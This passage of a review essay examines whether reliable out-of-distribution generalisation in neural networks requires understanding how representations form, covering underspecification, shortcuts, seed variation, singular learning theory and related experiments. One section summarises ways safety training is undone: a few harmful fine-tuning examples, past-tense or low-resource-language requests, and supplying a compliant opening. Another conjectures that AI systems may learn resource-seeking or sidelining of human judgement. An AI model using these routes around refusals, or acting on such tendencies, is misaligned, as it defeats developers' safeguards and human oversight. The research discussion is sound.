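# Does reliable out-of-distribution generalisation require understanding how neural networks form their representations?

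## What the question asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a score of the network's errors on a set of examples. Developers choose the examples, the network's layout (its architecture) and the training procedure, but they do not write the rule that the trained network follows. For large networks, nobody fully knows what that rule is.

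Generalisation is success on inputs that were not among the training examples. Developers usually test it by holding back a random part of their data, training the network on the rest, and scoring it on the part they held back. Because the split is random, the two parts resemble each other. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers on language-processing systems and warned that a very high score on such a split does not imply success in other conditions.

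Data of the same kind as the training set are in-distribution (ID). Data that differ from it systematically are out-of-distribution (OOD), such as photographs from a new make of camera, or legal contracts for a network trained only on news stories. Extrapolation means giving outputs for inputs beyond the range or combinations that training covered. Any network extrapolates in the weak sense that it returns some output for every input it can process, so the issue is whether the output is good.

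A neural network computes layers of intermediate numbers between its input and its output. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that encodes something about the input, such as whether a picture contains grass or what the subject of a sentence is. Formation is the process by which training produces representations and the mechanisms that use them. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can rely on a network on unfamiliar data without being able to explain that process.

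### Kinds of unfamiliar data

The dispute is mostly about four kinds of shift between training and test data: a new surface style, new combinations of familiar parts, greater length, and values outside the training range.

A change of surface style alters how the input looks but not the task. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studies such a change in a language model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote. These stories should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, so adding one typo to a chosen share of the words makes the text unfamiliar by a controlled amount. The toy setting avoids a problem with large language models, which train on so much text that it is hard to say what is OOD for them. A good answer from such a model to a question that looks new may rest on something very similar in its training data.

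*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a formal definition of generalisation to new combinations. A model is trained on some fixed-length sequences of operations and tested only on others, so it can be familiar with each operation without having seen any of the test sequences. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, ran an experiment of this type with two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other rotates the string by one position, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Small language models trained from scratch got 100 per cent of familiar combinations right. When they had to rotate twice, after training on the other three pairings, they got 0.01 per cent right. Their final answers were almost always wrong even though their intermediate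 steps matched the correct ones every time. Adding a tiny share of unseen cases to the training data fixed much of this. The models were deliberately trained on nothing but these two operations, so the result shows the risk of thin training coverage more than it predicts how broadly trained models would perform.

Greater length means longer inputs or more steps of a kind seen in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses length as its main test outside the training regime. It examines changes of structure separately, for instance with search trees (branching arrangements of sorted values) that are more lopsided than those in training. Models trained on composed tasks still beat the base model on all the shifted structures. Success on each kind of shift therefore has to be established separately.

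Predicting values outside the training range is the most literal form of extrapolation, and weather forecasting is a current example. AI forecasting models learn from a few decades of past weather, while physics-based models solve equations that still hold when a record is broken. In their review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models keep the advantage on record-breaking events, while AI models underestimate how often records are broken and by how much. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute that this shows a general inability to extrapolate. The AI models in the main global study each gave a single forecast. Training on squared error makes such a model predict the average of the possible futures, which flattens extremes whether or not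 the model can extrapolate.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems that produce a range of forecasts. On the heat and cold records of 2022, these systems beat the leading physics-based ensemble at almost every lead time and for almost every margin by which the record was broken. Their advantage grew with the margin for heat but shrank for wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the same advantage for heat. A local record is also not always new to the network. An unprecedented temperature for Oslo in May may be ordinary in Seville, and the training data cover both cities.

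### Why the data leave the answer open

Suppose the training data are the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the outputs 0, 2, 4 and 6. The function 2x fits them. So does 2x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because at each input one factor of the added product is zero.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 2x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 32 | 5,060 |

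Between 0 and 3 the two functions never differ by more than 1, but at 10 they differ by the added product, 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040. Both functions have zero training error, so the four points give no reason to prefer either. Multiplying the added product by any constant c keeps the fit perfect and makes the output at 10 equal to 20 + 5,040c, which can be any number. A fifth data point at x = 4 would distinguish between these two functions, but including a further factor of (x − 4) in the product would give a new family of functions that fit all five points.

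This is underspecification, in which several solutions fit the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Something besides the data has to determine which one the model learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term inductive bias for all the assumptions a model brings with it, including its architecture. For example, a preference for the polynomial of lowest degree selects 2x, which would be wrong if the longer formula had generated the points. A bias makes a definite extrapolation possible, but the extrapolation is correct only if the bias suits the source of the data. A neural network's bias results from its architecture and training procedure together, rather than from a single written rule, so it is hard to state and even harder to check.

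*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a less artificial example, a standard model of epidemics. Its parameters include the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, a transmission rate of 0.5 with four infectious days and a rate of 0.3 with twenty both give 0.25. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to data it had generated itself, so they knew it was the right model. Even so, the peaks of their forecasts differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting began.

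### Networks that differ only by chance

The same thing happens in full-size networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as initial weights and data order. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

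Most of that fall was common to all the copies and shows only that pixelation is hard for this kind of network. The evidence of underspecification is the spread between copies, which had the same training data and nearly the same ordinary scores. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger image collection, did better on pixelated pictures, averaging 55.5 per cent with a spread of 0.8 points. Its size had not removed the effect, though, since its spread on low-contrast pictures was 1.9 points, against 0.8 for the smaller network.

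The consequences can be practical. In the same work, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared the calibration of two copies, meaning how closely the probabilities each gave matched how often the disease was present. The two copies' calibration was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different for a fifth type absent from training.

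The widest spread comes from a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on a dataset called MNLI. The task is to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies began from the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On new MNLI sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

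McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, where crude word-matching fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both sentences use the same words. On items of this type, the copies scored between 0 and 66 per cent, with an average of 19. Guessing would give 50, so even the best copy did only modestly better than chance. On similar items with passive sentences, no copy scored above 4 per cent. Comparing seeds would never have exposed this failure, because all the copies shared it.

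McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end in many different places with equally low loss, and that which one it reaches is close to arbitrary. They propose stronger inductive biases, or training sets that represent more of the language. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that fits their suspicion. In the landscape of loss over all possible weights, the copies that did well on the word-overlap items and those that failed them lie in separate basins. The difference between the copies is therefore visible in their weights as well as in their answers, though knowing which basin a network ended in does not explain how it got there.

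BERT is small by present standards, and size may affect how much models vary between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word probabilities of language models over the course of training. Models with different seeds first became more alike and then diverged. The larger ones later slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. This is some reason to expect less variation from large models. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured agreement between predictions rather than success on a test like HANS, and agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones.

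### Shortcuts

A copy of BERT can fail HANS by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. They trained a simple network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes. The network learned position, and fell to random guessing once the positions no longer matched those in training. A convolutional network applies the same detectors all over the image, so its architecture would have ruled out this shortcut even though the training data allowed it.

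Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that newer language models also take shortcuts, relying on accidental links between sentence structure and subject matter, and that a user can exploit this to get past a model's refusals.

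Some shortcuts are not cases of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a network that didn't use it would have scored worse on familiar images. Retraining with a new seed would not help, because using the ink would still raise the score. The remedy has to start with different data. With the stars and moons, by contrast, a rule based on shape would have scored just as well as the rule the network learned, but nothing in the ordinary score favoured it.

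### Three readings of "requires"

A network can generalise without anyone being able to explain it. Some copies of BERT handled the swapped sentences far better than others, and nobody needed to understand any of them. The more interesting question is about reliability, or whether developers are justified in expecting a network to generalise when they don't understand how it formed its representations.

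Developers may need understanding to predict that a network will cope with a given kind of unfamiliar input, or to build networks that cope dependably, whatever the random seed. A developer might foresee a failure without knowing how to prevent it, or find a recipe that works without knowing where it will stop working. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who want a science of AI built on the study of training, grant that both are possible without understanding. One can predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs, and find a good procedure by searching through enough configurations. They regard such successes as opaque. The disagreement is over whether an opaque success can be trusted on a shift that nobody has tried.

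There are four competing answers to this question. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that developers who steer AI systems through training data must understand how the data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines generalisation. A second view is that larger networks, broader data and thorough testing are enough in practice, even if nobody understands the internals. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that inspecting a trained network on familiar inputs could reveal which other inputs will cause problems, provided the inspection methods meet scientific standards. The fourth view is that we can predict how a network will extrapolate from its architecture, data and training procedure, without looking inside it.

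## The view that developers must understand how representations form

Developers try to make a language model safe mainly by choosing its training data. They first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Then they fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most current methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, work in this indirect way. Developers choose the data and care about how the network generalises, but they do not understand the internal structure that connects the two.

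In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025), one of the group, defends the emphasis on data over architecture. Training the same architecture on different datasets gives completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development with industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions and know what product will come out. AI engineers control the data, architecture and training procedure and can forecast the loss, but they discover the system's other properties only after training. Tests cannot fully make up for this, because networks with equal scores can work differently inside. The group concludes that nobody yet has grounds for confidence in aligning much more capable systems, which may face conditions far from anything in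 their training.

Proponents of this view also worry that networks may learn pervasive patterns in human affairs that developers would not want a system to act on. Simple networks learn first, and most firmly, the patterns that account for most of the variation in their data. One such unwanted pattern is that gaining resources and influence helps with almost any goal. Another is that people make many poor decisions, and a highly capable system that learned this might sideline human judgement without openly contradicting it. Both examples are conjectures.

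### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues reach a similar position from the philosophy of science. They object that developers treat a finished model as a fixed object and patch its faults. Two such patches left the cause of the fault in place. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. When Google Photos labelled Black users as apes, Google tried for years to repair the fault, then stopped the product from recognising primates at all.

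They propose to measure progress towards understanding by three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, ideally before training starts. Developers can already do this for loss, and partly for memorisation. Researchers guessed that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods confirmed it. Without training a large model, nobody can yet predict which passages it will memorise.

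The second ability is to intervene during training. If a model were starting to memorise private information, developers could change the data before the memory became fixed. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. For example, a developer might want an image generator's pictures of each profession to include women in the same proportion as the real workforce. Using that proportion in the training pictures does not achieve this, and no known training method does.

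Because a method can work without anyone understanding why, Biderman and colleagues treat these abilities as signs of understanding, not proof of it. That makes their standard hard to apply. A safety engineer may not care why a method works if it works every time.

### Why learning can favour a simpler, less accurate solution

The most developed theory of how data determine which solution a model learns is singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. For instance, if a unit never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output.

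The theory measures a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it using V(ε), the volume of weight settings around a local minimum of the loss whose loss is higher than the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

Two examples, each with two weights a and b, show what this means. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is a²b⁴, they form a cross along the two axes, and its area shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 cuts the disc to a sixteenth of its area but the cross only to half. When λ is low, good settings fill more of the space, so specifying one takes little information. λ differs between the examples even though both have two weights, so it is not a count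 of weights. It is always half that count in models without the redundancy of the second example, which is why the disc has λ = 1.

The central result concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability according to how well that setting fits the data. Let the loss ℓ be the average negative log probability that the model gives to the right answer over n training examples. A setting's fit to all n examples is then e^(−nℓ), and the probability of a region of settings is proportional to the sum of e^(−nℓ) over that region.

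Consider a region around a minimum with loss ℓ. Settings whose loss is higher by much more than 1/n add almost nothing to the sum, because the exponential is tiny there. Settings within about 1/n of the minimum each add roughly e^(−nℓ), and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The sum is therefore roughly e^(−nℓ) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives a quantity called the free energy, which is lower for more probable regions:

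F ≈ nℓ + λ log n

The first term is the total misfit over all n examples. The second is a penalty for complexity, which arises because the volume of good settings shrinks faster when λ is high. The misfit grows in proportion to n, but the penalty grows only with log n.

Now compare a simple solution with one that is more accurate but more complex. Let |Δℓ| be the gap in loss and Δλ the gap in LLC. The simple solution pays n|Δℓ| more for misfit, and the accurate one pays Δλ log n more for complexity. The simple solution is therefore more probable as long as n|Δℓ| < Δλ log n, which rearranges to

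n / log n < Δλ / |Δℓ|

For a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 5, the right-hand side is 500. With natural logarithms, n / log n reaches 500 when n is about 4,170.

| Training examples, n | Extra misfit of the simple solution, 0.01n | Extra complexity cost of the accurate solution, 5 log n | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Accurate |

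These values are exponents, so the preference is strong on both sides. At 1,000 examples, the difference of 24.5 gives odds of tens of billions to one in favour of the simple solution.

Among solutions that fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning selects the simplest, meaning the one with the lowest LLC, however much data there is. This is a possible answer to underspecification. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are more concerned with solutions that fit unequally well. If the more accurate solution is the behaviour that developers intended, and the simpler one is a shortcut that is right in most cases, learning can settle on the shortcut even though the intended behaviour fits the data best.

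Rare situations make this more likely. Suppose the two solutions differ on only one example in 10,000, where their losses differ by 1. The average gap in loss is then 0.0001, and with the same LLC gap of 5 the crossover moves to about 671,000 examples. At that size, the training data contain about 67 examples of the rare situation, and the shortcut is still as probable as the intended rule.

The derivation has limits that its users acknowledge. It becomes accurate only asymptotically, as n grows, and it drops smaller terms that can matter when n is low. It also describes Bayesian learning, which takes too much computation to carry out exactly for a large network. Developers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a single setting of the weights in small steps, each based on a small random batch of data. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic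 potentials* (2026), there is little reason in advance to expect such methods to favour the solutions that Bayesian learning favours. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes the theory as exact only for Bayesian learning, but cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link to SGD as conjectural.

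A more important limit for unfamiliar data is that, according to Hoogland, the theory explains generalisation only within the training distribution. It supplies a first correction for a small shift, such as slightly more computer code and slightly less encyclopaedia text. Hoogland hopes that a few further corrections might cover larger shifts, but nobody has shown this. The free energy can indicate which solution learning will reach, but not how that solution will handle an input unlike the training data.

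### Whether ordinary training behaves the same way

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for the same trade-off in networks trained in the ordinary way. All four also worked on *You Are What You Eat*, so the theory's supporters ran this test. They used small transformers with two layers and 2.65 million weights. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

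Each input was a list of up to 16 pairs of x and y. In each pair, x was eight numbers and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The coefficients stayed the same within a list but changed between lists. The network had to infer them from the earlier pairs and predict the next y.

The training lists drew their coefficients from a fixed pool of M sets. A network could memorise the pool and give most weight to the sets that best matched the list so far. It could instead use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients from the list and so also works for sets outside the pool. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks but does badly on new coefficients.

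With a very small pool, the networks went straight to memorising. With pools of between 16 and 128 sets, their error on new coefficients first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they switched to memorising. With 362 or more, they came to behave like ridge regression and stayed that way until training ended. Pools of 182 and 256 gave results in between. In the 16 to 128 range, a developer who trained for longer would have made the network worse on unfamiliar tasks. The ordinary score would not have revealed this, because memorising does better on familiar tasks.

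The free-energy formula fits this pattern if the number of training steps replaces n. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the finished networks. The LLC of networks that memorised rose with the size of the pool, and overtook that of ridge regression at about the pool size where the temporary ridge phase began. The difference in loss between the two solutions shrank as the pool grew. At intermediate pool sizes, ridge regression was therefore simpler but less accurate than memorisation, so by the formula a network should learn ridge regression first and then replace it with memorisation.

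The formula fits the results only qualitatively. It did not predict the step at which a network would switch, and the boundary between 128 and 362 came from training networks on pools of many sizes. The formula also implies that every network should eventually switch away from ridge regression, but those trained on large pools never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have been too small or trained too briefly, or that SGD may differ from Bayesian learning, but they leave the question open. The formula's two main terms also do not explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later learns a simpler general rule.

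The experiment also complicates the safety argument. The simpler solution generalised until further training destroyed it, whereas Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a case where the simpler solution is the dangerous one. The LLC measures how simple a solution is, so a developer who knows the LLC still has to find out whether the simpler solution is the good one.

### How shallow safety training is

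The view also has empirical support. Small disturbances often undo a model's safety training, which should not happen if fine-tuning changed the model's structure deeply. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites findings that training on as few as ten harmful examples can make a safety-trained model comply with requests it used to refuse. Biderman and colleagues list milder disturbances that can also get past refusals, such as putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Further training on harmless material can weaken refusals too.

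This is partly because the training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and depends on a small share of the network's neurons, according to evidence described in *Beyond Safe Data*. A model trained in this way learns to open with a refusal, so an attacker who can supply the opening words of a compliant answer gets past most of the protection.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the fragility to dataset size, since fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. In their mathematical model, any further training disturbs what was learned from the smaller dataset much more. They tested this by fine-tuning two small models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started safer but deteriorated faster. The effect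 also grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining. These models are old and small, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safe behaviour depends on a few directions in weight space, along which even small movements do a lot of damage. Training on an unrelated task, such as maths tutoring, at first barely moves the weights in those directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them. Under their assumptions, this drift grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of training time, so doubling early training can multiply it by 16. The main derivation assumes that the original model meets its safety targets perfectly,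 though Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough.

They conclude that better data curation cannot remove the fragility, which is a problem for efforts to align models through data selection. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It compares standard safety training with a version that presents the examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. Safety training therefore does not have to be as shallow as it usually is, at least against attacks made through the prompt.

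Changes to pretraining also seem to last longer than changes made afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Keywords flagged suspect documents. In one version of the method, a small classifier then checked them, and the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

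Removing documents is suited to removing dangerous knowledge because a filter can identify the texts that knowledge comes from. A tendency to deceive has no such obvious source, although *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that descriptions of AI in pretraining texts affect how well a model behaves. Models pretrained on favourable descriptions remained better aligned than the baselines even after both received the same fine-tuning.

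These results are good evidence for acting early in training and against relying on late patches, but weaker evidence that developers must understand how representations form. O'Brien and colleagues needed no theory of internal structure, only the reasonable guess that a model will struggle to recall what it never read.

### The steam-engine analogy

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this sort of practical reasoning to stop being enough, and they cite the history of steam power. Engineers improved the steam engine by tinkering, long before anyone had a theory of heat. As they pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, accidents multiplied. Hoogland gives the example of a boat whose boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people. A House of Commons committee investigated, and over the following decades scientists developed thermodynamics. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues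 argue that engineers eventually needed this theory to run such machines safely, and that a modern nuclear plant could not operate safely without it. They suggest that AI systems will likewise push the world into conditions where past experience is a poor guide.

The history also gives some support to the opposing view. The committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Engineers could adopt all three without thermodynamics. Hoogland compares safety valves to today's guardrails, pressure tests to tests for dangerous capabilities, and wrought iron to models that are easier to interpret.

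Thermodynamics is also a theory of how an engine works, however the engine was built. The analogy therefore supports having some theory of neural networks more than it supports having a theory of how they form. Materials science, which Hoogland also mentions, is a closer match, because researchers there start with the properties they want and try to work out how to make a material that has them.

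### Why not inspect the structure directly?

The argument from structure to training has a gap. A network's response to an input depends on its architecture and weights, not on how the weights came about. If someone copied the weights of a trained network into an untrained one with the same architecture, the two would behave identically. So if structure determines behaviour, a person who fully understood the finished structure could predict the behaviour without knowing how training produced that structure.

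Biderman and colleagues reply that an analysis of one finished network applies only to that set of weights, and a new random seed may produce a different mechanism. They argue that an account of the training process applies to every network the process produces.

Proponents also argue that studying only the trained network can mislead researchers. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, and researchers once hoped that these would show how the networks worked. Leavitt and Morcos found that such neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later showed that they are left over from early training. But Leavitt and Morcos's experiments had exposed the mistake before Ranadive and colleagues explained where the neurons came from. The example therefore shows that studying how a puzzling structure formed can help explain it, but not that researchers must do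 so to avoid being misled.

The defenders' best answer is that inspecting a network might reveal that it has learned the wrong rule, but not how to make it learn the right one. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to work backwards from the desired structure to the training data that would produce it. They first did this in a language model of 3 million parameters, with a circuit that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" has already appeared, for example, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "cat" after the next "the". The circuit hardly formed when they gave no weight in training to the tokens that best exemplified this pattern, but it formed earlier and more strongly when they gave those tokens four times the usual weight.

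Their harder test used transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested. A network could therefore score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting. The two rules disagree on strings such as ))((, which never appeared in training.

For each training string, Wang and Murfet estimated how much giving it slightly more weight would change the LLC of each solution. This change is χ_N for the nesting rule and χ_C for the counting rule. Under simplifying conditions, the most efficient way to favour nesting is to re-weight each string in proportion to χ_C − χ_N, which gives more weight to strings that make counting more complex relative to nesting. They used these estimates to create two new datasets, adding strings that both rules reject, and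 trained 100 networks on each.

Networks trained on the original data got an average of 31.0 per cent of the unfamiliar strings right, because most had learned to count. When the training data included added strings meant to discourage nesting, the average fell to 0.4 per cent, and every network counted. With strings meant to discourage counting, the average rose to 49.7 per cent. Wang and Murfet changed how networks behaved on unfamiliar inputs without training them on any string for which counting and nesting give different answers. Testing or inspecting the finished networks could not by itself have changed their behaviour.

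Wang and Murfet could reliably produce the wrong rule, counting, but the average for the right one, nesting, was still only about half. The dataset meant to discourage counting also worked for an unintended reason. It was designed to raise the LLC of counting, but it lowered the LLC of both rules, and that of nesting by more. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large. They also describe the match between SGD and Bayesian learning as a hypothesis, for which their experiments are further evidence.

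The method depended on knowledge that developers usually lack. Wang and Murfet knew both candidate rules in advance, and they chose their strings by measuring networks they had already tested on the unfamiliar inputs. With a large language model, developers would first have to discover which rules are competing and which is safe.

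## The view that scale, broad data and testing are enough

Many engineers would train a larger network on more varied data, test it on the inputs its users are likely to supply, and fix the failures they found, without trying to find the competing rules. Most progress in AI has come this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) acknowledges that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. This admission carries some weight because Simon and colleagues want such a theory and believe one is emerging.

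Defenders of this view need only claim that work on data and tests improves reliability more than work on explaining how representations form, and they can accept that some failures will still happen. They can answer the steam-engine argument by pointing out that nobody has shown where tinkering with neural networks stops working.

By 2020, researchers had proposed many special training methods for handling new kinds of data, but their record is mixed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best of them. But ordinary training had not solved the problem either. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a later comparison on ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue samples, in which models still performed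 much worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

### Making unfamiliar inputs familiar

If a network fails on photographs from a new camera, engineers can add such photographs to its training data, but no dataset can cover every combination of concepts. A thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs and more than 8 trillion groups of five, so even a broadly trained network has to combine what it knows in new ways. Biderman and colleagues, who oppose the view that scale, broad data and testing are enough, cite several studies in which models could systematically combine only those concepts that had appeared in diverse contexts during training. Engineers can therefore aim to vary the contexts of each concept, which takes far less data than covering every combination. But even a huge dataset can leave a weakness wherever a concept always appears in the same setting.

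*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes such a weakness in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Classifiers trained on it to recognise blond hair typically also rely on whether the person is a man, because it contains very few blond men.

Developers can sometimes repair such faults without knowing how they arose. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) worked with Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Kumar reasoned that a trained network classifies typical pictures by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one at a time, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. Disturbing every training picture in the same way should therefore change mostly those answers. Kumar used these changes to identify the exceptions and rebalance the training data. Accuracy on the group the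 network handled worst rose from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, close to the 85.8 per cent achieved with correct group labels for every picture.

The method requires only a rough idea of how networks fit exceptions, but it can find only exceptions that are in the training data. If every waterbird in the data had been pictured on water, the method would have had no exceptions to find.

Testing has a similar limit. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 test cases at random from real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, the developer would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, so the rate is probably lower. But at a million uses a day, a rate just below that would still mean nearly 1,000 daily failures. The calculation also no longer applies if people start using the system differently.

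### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that networks that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too. They compared many models on shifted versions of standard image datasets and on satellite and wildlife photographs. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were closely correlated across models, regardless of architecture, amount of training data or length of training. Where this pattern holds, developers can better predict how a network will perform in conditions they have not tested.

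Suppose three networks score 80, 85 and 90 per cent on familiar pictures, and 60, 67.5 and 75 per cent on pictures from a new source. Each extra point of ID accuracy goes with 1.5 points of OOD accuracy, so a fourth network that scores 94 per cent on familiar pictures should score about 81 per cent on the new ones. A developer can make this prediction without knowing how any of the networks works, but drawing the line requires correct answers for the new pictures, which may be expensive to get. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares this line with a second one, based on how often pairs of networks give the same answer. Where the two lines coincide, a developer could estimate OOD accuracy without correct answers for the new pictures.

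A line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on unfamiliar data can fit well across networks of very different quality without helping to choose between two that are equally good on familiar data. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical ordinary accuracy, so the trend can hold even though their ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict their accuracy on pixelated photographs.

The pattern also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from training. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can even reverse, so that models with better ID accuracy have worse OOD accuracy. Noisy data and irrelevant input features can be enough to cause this, and shortcuts can contribute. The small transformers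 that switched from ridge regression to memorising similarly became better on familiar tasks and worse on new ones during training.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar data. The methods failed on datasets where an irrelevant attribute was strongly linked to the right answer, but worked reasonably well on subsets of images without such a link. Predicting performance from outside the network therefore works worst when the network may have learned a shortcut, which is when developers most need a warning.

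### Consistency on easy questions

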